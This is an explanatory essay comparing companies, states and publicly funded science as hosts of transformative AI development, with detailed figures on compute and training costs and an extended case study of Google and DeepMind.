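# Companies, States and Public Science as Developers of Transformative AI

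## What a host of AI development must supply, and who builds frontier AI now

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effect on society would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution. A related term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), is defined by ability rather than effect, and means AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. Many writers use AGI where others say transformative AI, usually because they assume that machines with that ability would soon remake the economy.

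People disagree about what kind of institution should build transformative AI. Companies make nearly all of the most capable AI systems today. Some people in government would like a larger part in the work, or to take it over entirely, and some researchers would prefer something closer to public science. They disagree partly about competence and partly about trust. The two are easily confused, but an institution can be very good at making a powerful technology and still be a poor choice to control it.

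The host of an AI project is the institution that employs the developers, pays for the computing, and decides what they build and release. Hosts come in three pure types. A company answers to its owners and is funded by investment and sales. In a state-controlled programme, a government sets the goal, pays for the work and directs it. In publicly funded science, taxpayers also provide the money, but researchers in universities and institutes choose most of the problems themselves and usually publish what they find.

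Pure types are rare, because ownership, funding and control can belong to different parties. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps public data on the industry, lists Oracle as the owner of the computing cluster at a data centre in Abilene, Texas, planned for OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Epoch also quotes a report of the expected contracts, which were a lease to Oracle, a lease from Oracle to Microsoft, and a rental from Microsoft to OpenAI. Under this arrangement, OpenAI would decide what ran on the machines but own none of them. Epoch uses the label "Public/Private" for a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi that the Emirati firm G42 is building with several American companies.

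Whether an AI developer is private or public depends on who owns it, who funds it and who makes its decisions, and a government can change one of these without changing the others. Nationalisation is when a government takes both ownership and control of a private company or industry. Under soft nationalisation, it gains control through contracts, orders, licences or other means, but leaves ownership mostly unchanged.

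### The inputs

Whatever its type, a host has to bring together compute, skilled people, data and money. A commercial host needs customers as well.

Compute is the computing capacity used to develop, train and run AI models. Analysts usually measure it against the H100, a chip from the American firm Nvidia, and convert other chips into "H100-equivalents". According to estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI had access to about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. The 2025 fleet drew 1.9 gigawatts, enough for roughly 1.5 million American homes. No host, including governments, is self-sufficient in compute. A single Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

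Chips are of little use without people who know what to run on them. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes the dependence in terms of experiments. Researchers come up with ideas and write the code to test them, and compute runs the tests. Without chips a team never learns which of its ideas were any good, and without a team the chips have no experiment to run. Tadepalli borrows a simple equation for this from Ryan Greenblatt, who writes on AI risk:

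software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

The exponents add up to one, so doubling both inputs doubles the rate of progress. Doubling labour alone raises it by about 46%, and doubling compute alone by about 37%. The exact exponents are not reliable, but the diminishing returns from adding only one input matter when comparing hosts. A university department with brilliant people and few chips gains less and less from each further hire, and a ministry that fills a hall with chips before it has a research team has the same problem with further chips.

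AI can now do some of the labour too. METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimated that research at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, had sped up over the past year and that AI accounted for 80% of the speed-up. Tadepalli puts AI's share below half, after adjusting for the growth in research compute over the same period. Even at the lower figure, a host with strong models of its own would have an advantage in building the next ones, and a newcomer could not get that advantage by hiring.

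Money seems to help less with data than with any other input. Stanford HAI cites an Epoch AI projection that, under certain assumptions, developers will run out of human-written training text between 2026 and 2032. One possible substitute is synthetic data, which is text generated by models. As of early 2026, there was no definitive evidence that it could fully make up for the shortage in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, though mixing it with real text can speed up that stage five- to tenfold. By pruning, deduplicating and curating its data, the non-profit Allen Institute for AI built OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which achieves results comparable to those of xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly ninety times fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Small and public hosts can compete on that kind of work, at least on some benchmarks.

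### What a training run costs, and what it leaves out

Developers measure the size of a training run in operations, the individual calculations that chips perform. A run of 10^26 operations is a useful one to price because California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use that number as a threshold for frontier models, which are among the most capable at a given time.

An H100 sustains roughly 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice. At that rate, the run needs 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours. Thirty thousand chips would finish it in a little over three months. At $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $140 million.

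The $2 hourly price is an assumption. Rental rates rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and the same rise from $2 would bring the cost of the run to about $180 million. But $2 is roughly right for a large buyer. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, which works out at a little under $2 an hour if its fleet averaged a million H100-equivalents over the year. The example is also consistent with the reported cost of a real model. Anthropic told Ethan Mollick, a business-school professor who writes about AI, that its Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Mollick added this to one of his articles, and the software developer Simon Willison (2025) quoted it on his blog. At the example's price, $30 million buys about 2 × 10^25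 operations, which is below 10^26.

A bill of $140 million would sink most university departments. For OpenAI it is less than 1% of what the company reportedly paid for computing in 2025. The rest went on things that a price for the final run leaves out:

- Running finished models for users took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, by Epoch's reading of reported figures. A training run ends, whereas this cost comes back with every question that one of around a billion users types.
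- Experiments took most of the research half, if 2025 resembled 2024. Before a team commits to a final run it tries out many designs at smaller scale, and it pays for the failures too.
- Staff come on top of the computing bill. For illustration only, 500 researchers at a million dollars a year each would cost more than three such runs.

Anthropic's accounts look similar. Josh You found in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that its compute and infrastructure cost $433 million in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. At that third-quarter rate, $140 million lasts a little over a day. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) estimates that most of the $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers.

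In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, described the company's pretraining record since its early models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He wrote that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that set new marks for performance (summarized in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). He attributed most of the growth in capability in recent years to better algorithms, and thought it possible that a developer could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations in a single run. Yet he also called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) all consume it, as the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*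 (2026). Since synthetic data takes compute to produce, the shortage of human text has partly become a need for more chips.

The count includes the later stages of training, as the forum user backslashN (2026) pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform*, but Vladimir Nesov observed in a reply there that the word "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more. Nesov guesses that the company's next big run will use 1.5 × 10^27 operations. Even that would cost only about $2 billion at the example's price, around a fifth of one quarter's spending on compute. A large error in the estimate therefore wouldn't change the conclusion that a host that can afford only the final run cannot stay at the frontier.

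It may be able to follow the leaders at a distance. The compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of about three each year, according to earlier work cited by Barnett (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. On that trend, the $140 million run costs about $47 million a year later and $15 million the year after, which is within reach of a national research budget. But these savings depend on better algorithms, and Barnett stresses that finding them also takes compute, since researchers must run experiments to develop and check each idea. A follower therefore saves money only as long as it can learn of the leaders' ideas.

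Companies pay for all this with investors' money and, increasingly, with sales. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and according to Epoch AI, this kind of growth and the funding it attracts are how Anthropic and OpenAI can secure a larger share of the world's chips. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that compute costs had risen to 58% of Anthropic's revenue by the third quarter. A company in that position can hardly hold a product back for long without financial strain. A public host has no customers to lose, but a legislature must keep renewing its budget, and few legislatures have ever been asked to renew one this large for research on a single technology.

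### Who builds now

Companies dominate AI development, as that list of inputs would suggest. According to Stanford HAI's index, which uses data from Epoch AI, industry produced 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025, academia produced one, and the two together produced five. The other two came from elsewhere. Epoch lists a model as notable if it advanced the state of the art, has historical importance or gathered many citations. OpenAI produced 19 of the 95, Google 12 and the Chinese firm Alibaba 11. By country, the United States produced 50 and China 30.

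Epoch's staff pick the models by hand, so the list is not a complete count, and they keep adding old models as well as new ones. The numbers here are from a snapshot of 12 February 2026. A tally gives a specialised model with many citations the same weight as the best general system in the world, so it measures activity better than it measures who leads. The sector label records where the authors work, not who finances their employer, so a Chinese company with state investors counts as industry. The numbers also slightly understate the role of universities, because academics take part as partners. Tsinghua University in Beijing, for example, contributed to four of the year's models.

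Ownership of AI supercomputers has shifted toward companies, as model development has. In Epoch AI's data, the private sector's share of these systems' computing capacity rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. Early leaders such as Summit belonged to governments and universities. Public capacity grew by a factor of 1.8 a year, or about 34 times over six years, but private capacity grew by a factor of 2.7 a year because AI's rising economic value gave companies more reason to buy supercomputers.

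This dataset is less precise than its round percentages suggest. For many of the large planned sites, Epoch infers the computing power from a reported electricity supply and a guess at the chip, and it marks such entries as rough or uncertain. The private share also depends a little on how one counts clusters with mixed ownership, which need their own category. Because the entries rest on announcements, press reports and similar public sources, the dataset would probably miss a cluster that an intelligence agency or a cautious company kept quiet about.

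Five private hyperscalers (very large cloud and data-centre companies) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. They are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Epoch AI warns that its ownership data does not capture every chip and is sparser before 2023. It compares chips by their highest rated speed for 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format, which does not exactly match their performance on real workloads.

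The companies that train the best-known AI models mostly do not own the chips they use. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware. At the end of 2025 Anthropic was using around 1.2 million H100-equivalents, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 1.7 million, nearly all rented from cloud providers. In 2026 it agreed to pay a direct rival, xAI (Elon Musk's AI company, now part of SpaceX), up to $15 billion a year to rent all of the Colossus 1 data centre and part of a second site. The five best-supplied frontier developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, according to an estimate presented as more tentative than Epoch's standard work. The rest serves recommendation systems, smaller developers and open models, among other uses.

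That leaves a handful of hardware owners with physical control of frontier AI, and they could in principle cut off the developers who rent from them. The developers have day-to-day control. It also means that computing capacity exists outside the leading laboratories, so a government that wanted a frontier programme might find it easier to requisition or rent chips than to find people to use them.

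The counts for 2025 are already a year behind, but the strongest models in the figures that Kaplan published in December 2026 still belong to companies. Some of these models are not on sale, so the models on the market lag behind the frontier. 机器之心 reported that on Anthropic's internal capability index, the company's best public model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 179.4 and an unreleased model from November scored 186.3. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4, though Anthropic tested it in its public configuration and its own models in their best internal one.

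### Five tests for a host

Leading on such an index settles only one of five tests for a host of transformative AI development. Capability is whether the host can assemble the inputs and build systems at or near the frontier. Restraint is its readiness to delay, limit or abandon a system that looks dangerous, even when rivals are pressing on and waiting costs money. Security is its ability to protect models and research secrets from thieves and foreign intelligence services.

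For a host to be accountable, outsiders such as courts, regulators, auditors or voters must be able to learn what it is doing and make it change course. Benefit sharing concerns who gains from the technology and on what terms. Benefits can spread through low prices, taxes, published research or open weights (the release of a trained model's numerical parameters so that others can run and modify the model).

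A host can rarely do well on all five at once. Open weights spread the benefits widely, but nobody can recall them if the model turns out to be dangerous, so sharing can permanently weaken restraint. Capability and restraint also compete for chips, since capability researchers could use the compute that goes to safety work. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its research compute over eight days in July 2026, and that research driven by AI took about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The 6% is weak evidence about the company's priorities, since the period was short and some safety work needs few chips.

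Openness about training also has drawbacks for developers. They withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025, which, as Stanford HAI points out, makes it harder for outside researchers to reproduce results or check safety claims. Laboratories usually keep the compute behind each model secret too, for competitive reasons. When the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish joined Kaplan in disclosing that most of the year's Claude models were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, he conceded that the disclosure would put the company at some disadvantage to its rivals, as the Chinese news site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He thought the matter too important to keep quiet, because a legal threshold at that level can miss highly capable models. Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for a threshold ten times lower, which McCandlish expects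 to burden Anthropic more than most other developers.

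## Google: how a company took the lead, and what its lead proves

Google has been near the front of AI research for longer than any other company. By Stanford HAI's count, it produced 191 notable models between 2014 and 2025, including those from its London laboratory, DeepMind. Meta produced 86, OpenAI 59 and Microsoft 42, slightly fewer combined than Google. Google is the obvious example for anyone who thinks companies should build transformative AI, but it is a complicated one. It funded the research from its search business, in which a court later found an illegal monopoly, and many of its researchers had trained on public grants. OpenAI, a far smaller company, was the first to turn Google's most important invention into a product the public wanted.

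### Advertising profits, chips and acquisitions

Larry Page and Sergey Brin founded Google in 1998, and two years later the company began selling advertisements alongside its search results. Someone who searches for "emergency plumber" is about to spend money, so plumbers bid against one another to appear at the top of the page, and showing one more page costs Google almost nothing. The profits could support research that might not pay off for a decade. In 2011 Jeff Dean, Greg Corrado and Andrew Ng started Google Brain, a group within the company working on neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples by adjusting large numbers of internal weights. At the time, many computer scientists still doubted that neural networks would prove very useful.

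Google soon had a reason to build its own chips. Its engineers projected in 2013 that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, the company would have to double its data centres just to run the speech-recognition networks. Their answer was the tensor processing unit, or TPU, which Norman Jouppi and colleagues described in *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (2017). A neural network spends most of its time multiplying large grids of numbers, and an ordinary processor wastes much of that time moving the numbers to and from memory. The TPU has a grid of 256 by 256 multipliers that hand their results directly to their neighbours, so the chip can use a number many times after reading it once. Each of the 65,536 multipliers does one multiplication and one addition per cycle, at 700 million cycles a second:

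65,536 × 2 × 700 million ≈ 92 trillion operations a second

Jouppi and colleagues found that the TPU ran Google's own workloads about 15 to 30 times faster than the server processors and graphics chips of its generation. The first version could only run networks that were already trained, but the second, in 2017, could also train them.

Designing a chip is expensive but making more copies is fairly cheap, so the TPU project made sense only for a company with an enormous amount of computing to do. Google already had that in search, translation and advertising. By the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google's TPUs matched the computing capacity of almost 4 million H100s, with a plausible range of 3.1 to 4.5 million. The other large American cloud companies still relied mostly on Nvidia.

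Google also gained researchers by buying their companies. In 2013 it acquired a company consisting of Geoffrey Hinton, a neural-network researcher at the University of Toronto, and two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever. Their network had won the leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin in 2012. In January 2014 Google bought DeepMind, which Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman had founded in 2010 with the stated aim of building AGI. DeepMind had almost no revenue, and press reports put the price between $400 million and $650 million.

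DeepMind then produced AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins. In 2019 alone it lost £477 million, and Alphabet, Google's parent company since 2015, wrote off £1.1 billion that the laboratory owed. A start-up with those losses would have needed very patient investors. DeepMind had one in Alphabet, which could cover the year's loss with a few days' revenue from search advertising.

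### The transformer, and how OpenAI overtook Google

In June 2017 Ashish Vaswani and seven co-authors, nearly all of them at Google, published *Attention Is All You Need*. They were working on machine translation. The best translation systems of the time read a sentence one word after another, so the calculation for the fiftieth word had to wait for the forty-ninth, and information from early words tended to fade. *Attention Is All You Need* proposed the transformer, a network design that relates every word to every other word in a single step.

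For each word, the network computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It then combines them:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) × V

Multiplying the queries Q by the keys K gives a score for each pair of words. Dividing by the square root of d, the length of a key, keeps the scores from growing too large. The softmax function turns the scores for each word into weights that add up to one, and the network uses those weights to mix the values V. In "the trophy did not fit in the suitcase because it was too big", a well-trained network can give "trophy" a high weight when processing "it". The calculation consists of large multiplications that a chip can do in parallel, which is the kind of work TPUs and graphics chips do best.

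The largest version trained for three and a half days on eight Nvidia chips, or 672 chip-hours, and scored 28.4 on a standard English-to-German translation test, more than two points above the previous best. The 10^26-operation run priced earlier would take about 69 million chip-hours, on much faster chips. A university department could have afforded the experiment that underlies nearly all of today's frontier models. Google's advantage in 2017 was having these eight people in the same place, with the freedom to try it.

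Google published the transformer design, and competitors built on it freely. OpenAI used it to train its first GPT model in 2018 and a far larger one, GPT-3, in 2020. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and it gained a million users in five days and, the bank UBS estimated, 100 million in two months.

Google already had its own chatbot, LaMDA, which it had announced in May 2021 but kept almost entirely in-house. Shortly after ChatGPT appeared, CNBC reported that Dean had told staff Google had to move more cautiously than a start-up because it faced far more "reputational risk" if a chatbot made things up. Google also had a commercial reason to hesitate, since a single written answer leaves less room for advertisements than a page of links. Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, had left in 2021 after failing to persuade Google to release a chatbot.

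Google's caution did not last long. It announced a rival product, Bard, in February 2023, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion of market value in one day after people noticed a mistake about a space telescope in the promotional material. In April it merged Google Brain and DeepMind, which had been running separate research programmes and competing for the same chips, into Google DeepMind under Hassabis. The merged laboratory released the first Gemini model that December.

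### Where Google stands in late 2026

The balance has shifted more than the cumulative count of notable models shows. OpenAI made 19 notable models in 2025, about a third of its all-time total, while Google made 12, about 6% of its own. Anthropic has made only 13 since 2014, but it now regularly has the best model in the world.

Google's total compute is also a flattering measure of its position. The company owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world's total. But Epoch AI points out that about half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which rents chips to other companies, including Anthropic, and runs Gemini for corporate customers. DeepMind shares the other half with recommendation systems and other internal uses. Epoch's best guess is that DeepMind uses slightly under half of Google's compute, counting the chips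 that run its models for cloud customers. That is under 2.5 million H100-equivalents, or under 2 million if three months' worth of newly sold chips were not yet running. OpenAI had about 1.7 million, and Epoch could not tell whether DeepMind or OpenAI had more.

The year 2026 went badly for Google until the autumn. Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and Alphabet, said in May that the next major model would arrive in June. *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026) reports that the model never came out and that poor morale at DeepMind contributed to the delay. Shazeer, whom Google had brought back in 2024 in a deal reportedly worth $2.7 billion, left again, this time for OpenAI. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, went to Anthropic.

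Gemini 4 Argon followed on 30 September. Kavukcuoglu (2026) presented it in *Gemini 4 Argon* as a model for coding, office work and cyber defence. It scored 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. Mantell and Stewart (2026) wrote in *The Epoch Brief* that this was the closest Google had been to the frontier since February. Four weeks later Google announced a stronger model, Gemini 4 Carbon.

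Carbon ranked first on Artificial Analysis' well-known Intelligence Index, with 59 points. It had the top score on four of the nine component tests but trailed Claude Opus 5.5 by 59 to 62 on coding agents (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). Google had not held first place for eight months (박, *구글 '제미나이4 카본', 프런티어 AI 1위…오픈AI·앤트로픽 제쳐*, 2026). Carbon also topped the November votes on Arena, where people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them. It had 1,526 points and Claude Opus 5.5 had 1,507 (IT之家, *AI大模型周榜*, 2026). On the standard formula for such ratings, a 19-point gap means voters would prefer Carbon to Claude Opus 5.5 about 53% of the time.

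Google opened Carbon to the general public on 10 November, nearly two weeks after announcing it. By then Franzen (2026), in *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now publicly available*, was already describing its leading benchmark scores in the past tense. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on Epoch's index that same week. When Hong (2026) tested the newest systems in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, the top two systems on that index came from Anthropic and OpenAI. Google is clearly back among the three leading developers, but whether it ranks first depends on which test is used and in which week.

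Google is paying heavily for its lead. In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet took in $127.58 billion, about half of it from search, and earned an operating profit of $40.58 billion (Xinhua, *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income*, 2026). It spent $51.4 billion that quarter on data centres, chips and other capital goods, more than twice as much as a year before. *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports expected capital spending of $200 billion for 2026 and $300 billion for 2027. Alphabet's cash flow after investment was negative $9.1 billion, and it had raised $84.8 billion in June by selling new shares. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet's filing also lists $1.08 trillion of commitments, some running past 2031.

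### The argument from the lead

People often cite the success of Google and its rivals as a reason to leave transformative AI to companies. The reasoning usually stays implicit. Written out in full, it has four premises:

1. Companies lead in AI capability.
2. They lead because of how markets work.
3. Whatever produced the lead will go on producing it.
4. The institution that leads in capability is the best host.

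If all four claims are true, companies should build transformative AI. But the claims are separate, and evidence for one does little to support the others.

Few dispute that companies lead, given their share of notable models and their position at the top of the public rankings. A government could conceivably have a secret model that matches theirs, but it would need a very large number of chips and several hundred researchers whose absence nobody had noticed. Companies lead as a group, but the case is weaker for any one company, because Google invented the transformer, fell behind, and recovered after almost four years.

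#### Market power or competition

Crediting "markets" for the lead is imprecise, because the word can mean either competition, where rivals force one another to improve, or private ownership and profit, including the profits of a company with few rivals. Google did its most important research under the second condition. In August 2024 the American judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. Google handled about 90% of searches in the United States, and in 2021 it paid $26.3 billion, mostly to phone makers and browser companies, to be the default search engine. That was about forty times DeepMind's loss in 2019.

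Google Brain and DeepMind are close to ideal examples of the economist Joseph Schumpeter's theory of innovation. In *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), he argued that large companies with some shelter from competition are the main source of innovation. In a perfectly competitive market, a company earns just enough to stay in business, so it has nothing to spend on a ten-year research project, and rivals would copy the results anyway.

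Kenneth Arrow reached a different conclusion in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), arguing that a monopolist has less to gain from an invention than a newcomer does, because the invention partly replaces profits the monopolist already has. Arrow modelled inventions that cut production costs, but the reasoning also applies to new products. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Google's search business earns 100 a year. A company that owned both search and a chatbot would earn 110, since many of the chatbot's users would otherwise have searched. If a newcomer launches the chatbot instead, the newcomer earns 40 and search profits fall to 60.

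While Google feels safe, launching the chatbot is worth 110 − 100 = 10 to it. It is worth 40 to the newcomer, which has nothing to lose. Once Google is sure that the newcomer is coming, it can earn 110 with the chatbot or 60 without it, so the chatbot is worth 50. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery made this second point in *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1982), that a monopolist under threat can have a stronger motive to innovate than its challenger if a single owner of both products would earn more than the two rivals combined. A company can therefore go from moving slowly to rushing within a year, even though its laboratories haven't changed. By the end of 2022 Google could no longer pre-empt anyone, but its behaviour before and after ChatGPT fits the pattern well.

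Schumpeter's theory thus explains the research, and Arrow's explains the delay in using it. Defenders of markets can fairly reply that the system as a whole worked. OpenAI saw an opening that the monopolist had left and built a chatbot without being ordered to, and Google responded within months. Mehta wrote in September 2025 that generative AI had changed the course of the case, and he declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser, partly because new competition had appeared. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that monopoly profits alone drove progress. But the system that worked included a sheltered company that paid for open research as well as an outsider that exploited it, and its success is no reason to expect the same results from competition without such a company.

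#### Public money

Google also began with some help from the state. Page and Brin developed their search engine as graduate students at Stanford, within a digital library project. In their 1998 paper on the engine, they thanked the National Science Foundation, which funds basic research in America, the defence research agency DARPA and the space agency NASA for supporting the project. Brin also had a National Science Foundation fellowship.

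Neural networks depended on public support for longer. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which gets much of its money from governments, began a programme on them in 2004, led by Hinton, when such work was hard to fund elsewhere. Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who later shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton, were members. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Bengio introduced the attention mechanism for translation in 2014, three years before the transformer, and acknowledged the institute and Canada's national research council for science and engineering among their funders.

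In *The Entrepreneurial State* (2013), Mariana Mazzucato uses cases like these to argue that governments do more than repair market failures. She holds that they often fund a technology at its earliest and riskiest stage, when private investors cannot tell whether it will ever pay, and that companies arrive later and keep the gains. She concludes that the public should get a direct return, for instance through shares or royalties. In Google's case, Stanford owned the patent on the search method, licensed it to Google for shares, and sold them for $336 million, while the taxpayers who had supported the project received no shares.

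Alberto Mingardi objected in *A Critique of Mazzucato's Entrepreneurial State* (2015) that paying for research is different from foreseeing or creating what others make of it. The officials who funded Stanford's project wanted better digital libraries and had no plan for an advertising company. A list of famous successes also leaves out the grants that led nowhere and what taxpayers might have done with the money. The public also gets a return through taxes. Alphabet's worldwide income-tax bill for 2024 was $19.7 billion, about twice the National Science Foundation's annual budget.

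Mingardi is right that a grant does not earn the state credit for everything that follows. Still, a large part of the explanation for Google's lead lies outside markets, which counts against the premise that markets explain it. Small sums of public money supported people and ideas long before anyone could sell the ideas. This is a strong argument for funding science, but it gives little reason to expect the same agencies to run a data centre with a million chips.

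#### The missing comparison

Even if markets had done all of it, that would not show that they did better than a state would have, because no state is known to have spent comparable sums on a frontier model. Comparing Google DeepMind with a university laboratory mostly means comparing their budgets. Finding out which kind of institution is better at the work would require a public programme with similar chips and salaries, and none exists.

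States have spent on this scale for other purposes. Casey Dreier of the Planetary Society estimates that the Apollo programme cost about $257 billion in 2020 dollars over 13 years. Alphabet expects to spend $200 billion on capital investments in 2026 alone, though much of that will go on serving cloud customers.

The evidence supports a modest version of the premise, that companies have so far been much better than governments at raising money for AI. Private investors gave Alphabet $84.8 billion for an AI expansion that may never pay off, and no legislature has done anything similar. Supporters of market-led development would say the lack of a public rival is itself evidence, because the ability to raise money is part of an institution's capability. That has some force as a description of the past decade, but it shows that governments have been unwilling to pay, and unwillingness can end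 quickly, as it did for Apollo after the Soviet Union put a man into orbit. The evidence doesn't show how well a government would spend the same money.

#### Whether the lead will last

The next step in the argument depends on the causes of Google's lead still being at work, and some plainly are. Google designs its own chips, and its manufacturing partner Broadcom doubled the computing power it shipped in TPUs in a single quarter of 2026, according to Bogaart and colleagues. Google's Gemini app has a billion users. Its cloud business has doubled its revenue in a year and now provides more than a quarter of operating profit, so AI is starting to pay for itself.

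Advertising profits, the oldest cause of Google's lead, are becoming less of an advantage. In Google's early years as an AI developer, they covered the research many times over, and shareholders barely noticed the cost. Alphabet's capital spending now exceeds its operating profit from all its businesses, and outside investors make up part of the difference. These investors are less willing to wait for returns than Google was when its search monopoly funded the research. When Alphabet published its third-quarter results, its shares fell by more than 11% in after-hours trading, even though operating profit was 30% higher than a year before. Gerut reports that one worry was that AI would take business from search, where revenue growth had slowed from 19% to 12% over the year.

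Open publication has declined too. OpenAI could build on the transformer because Google had described it in full. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on generative AI papers it considered strategic. This protects Google's position in the short run. But the field advanced quickly in the 2010s because ideas moved between companies and universities. If each company now keeps its best ideas to itself, past progress becomes a less reliable guide to future progress.

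The case for markets does not depend much on Google in particular. If Google falters, its researchers can move to OpenAI, Anthropic or a new company, as many already have, and continue the work there. That seems right, so companies in general will quite likely keep their lead over the next few years. It also means that the leading company must keep spending and releasing products to stay ahead, which is directly relevant to whether it is also the safest developer.

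#### Whether the leader is the best host

The last premise moves from who *can* build transformative AI to who *should*. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) examines a version of this leap in two essays by the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. In Barkett's reading, each essay treats AGI as practically inevitable and its author's company as indispensable to a good outcome. Yet the companies' authority comes from technical skill and capital, not from any electorate. A close reading of two essays cannot show that the public accepts these claims, and Barkett did not study Google. But any leader, including Google, needs a separate argument for why it should hold the power its skill gives it.

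One can argue that only an organisation at the frontier can study the most capable systems directly, and that a cautious organisation that falls behind loses its influence over how others behave. Google's size could also help, since a company with many profitable products can afford to hold one back. Its record on restraint is mixed. It kept LaMDA from the public for well over a year, and its fear of embarrassment had the same effect as caution. But that restraint depended on having no serious rival, and it ended within about ten weeks of ChatGPT's release, when competition pushed Google to move faster.

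The staged release of Gemini 4 is better evidence of restraint. Google gave both Argon and Carbon to selected cybersecurity defenders before other customers, and it put Argon through the American government's voluntary pre-release process, which future managers could skip. The months of delay before Argon should not count as restraint, because the reporting attributes them partly to low morale, and some employees told Bloomberg that the model had disappointed them in internal tests. Google disputed that account.

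In terms of security, a technical lead mostly makes a company a more attractive target. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Prosecutors showed that Ding had taken more than a thousand pages of confidential material on Google's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with companies in China. Ding pasted text from internal documents into a notes application on a company laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account, and Google did not notice for months. The case shows that a company can lead technically without having good security, though one theft cannot show that a government laboratory would have done better.

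Accountability is the hardest of the tests for Google. Courts can hear cases against it, and shareholders can sell their shares. But Page and Brin have long held just over half of the shareholder votes together, so other investors cannot outvote them, and the public has no vote. This has also worried people inside the company, including DeepMind's founders, who spent years trying to move control of their most powerful technology out of Google's hands.

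### DeepMind's attempt to become independent

When Google bought DeepMind, the founders asked that Google not use their technology for military purposes and that an ethics board oversee it. *DeepMind and Google: the battle to control artificial intelligence* (Hal Hodson, *1843*, 2019) reports that a legal agreement gave the board control over any AGI that DeepMind might create. Google never published the board's membership, and outsiders cannot know whether the board would have had the final say in a dispute.

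The founders wanted something firmer. Parmy Olson described their negotiations with Google in the *Wall Street Journal* in 2021, citing people familiar with them. DeepMind's leaders reasoned that no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they hoped to build, and they proposed a legal structure like those non-profit groups use. At a staff retreat in Scotland in 2017, they told employees that DeepMind planned to separate from Google and become a "global interest company". After years of talks, the leaders told staff in April 2021 that Google had ended the negotiations. A board made up mostly of senior Google executives would oversee DeepMind's work instead.

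Google had clear reasons to refuse. It had bought the laboratory, covered its losses and written off its debts, and DeepMind's revenue came almost entirely from other parts of Alphabet. An independent DeepMind would have needed Google's money and chips while denying Google control of the results. No board would readily accept those terms, so the episode is evidence about commercial owners in general. The founders had fame, scarce skills and a written agreement, and they were negotiating when AGI still looked far away. If they could not get binding limits on the owner, a later group of employees will probably find it harder, because the technology is now worth far more to the owner.

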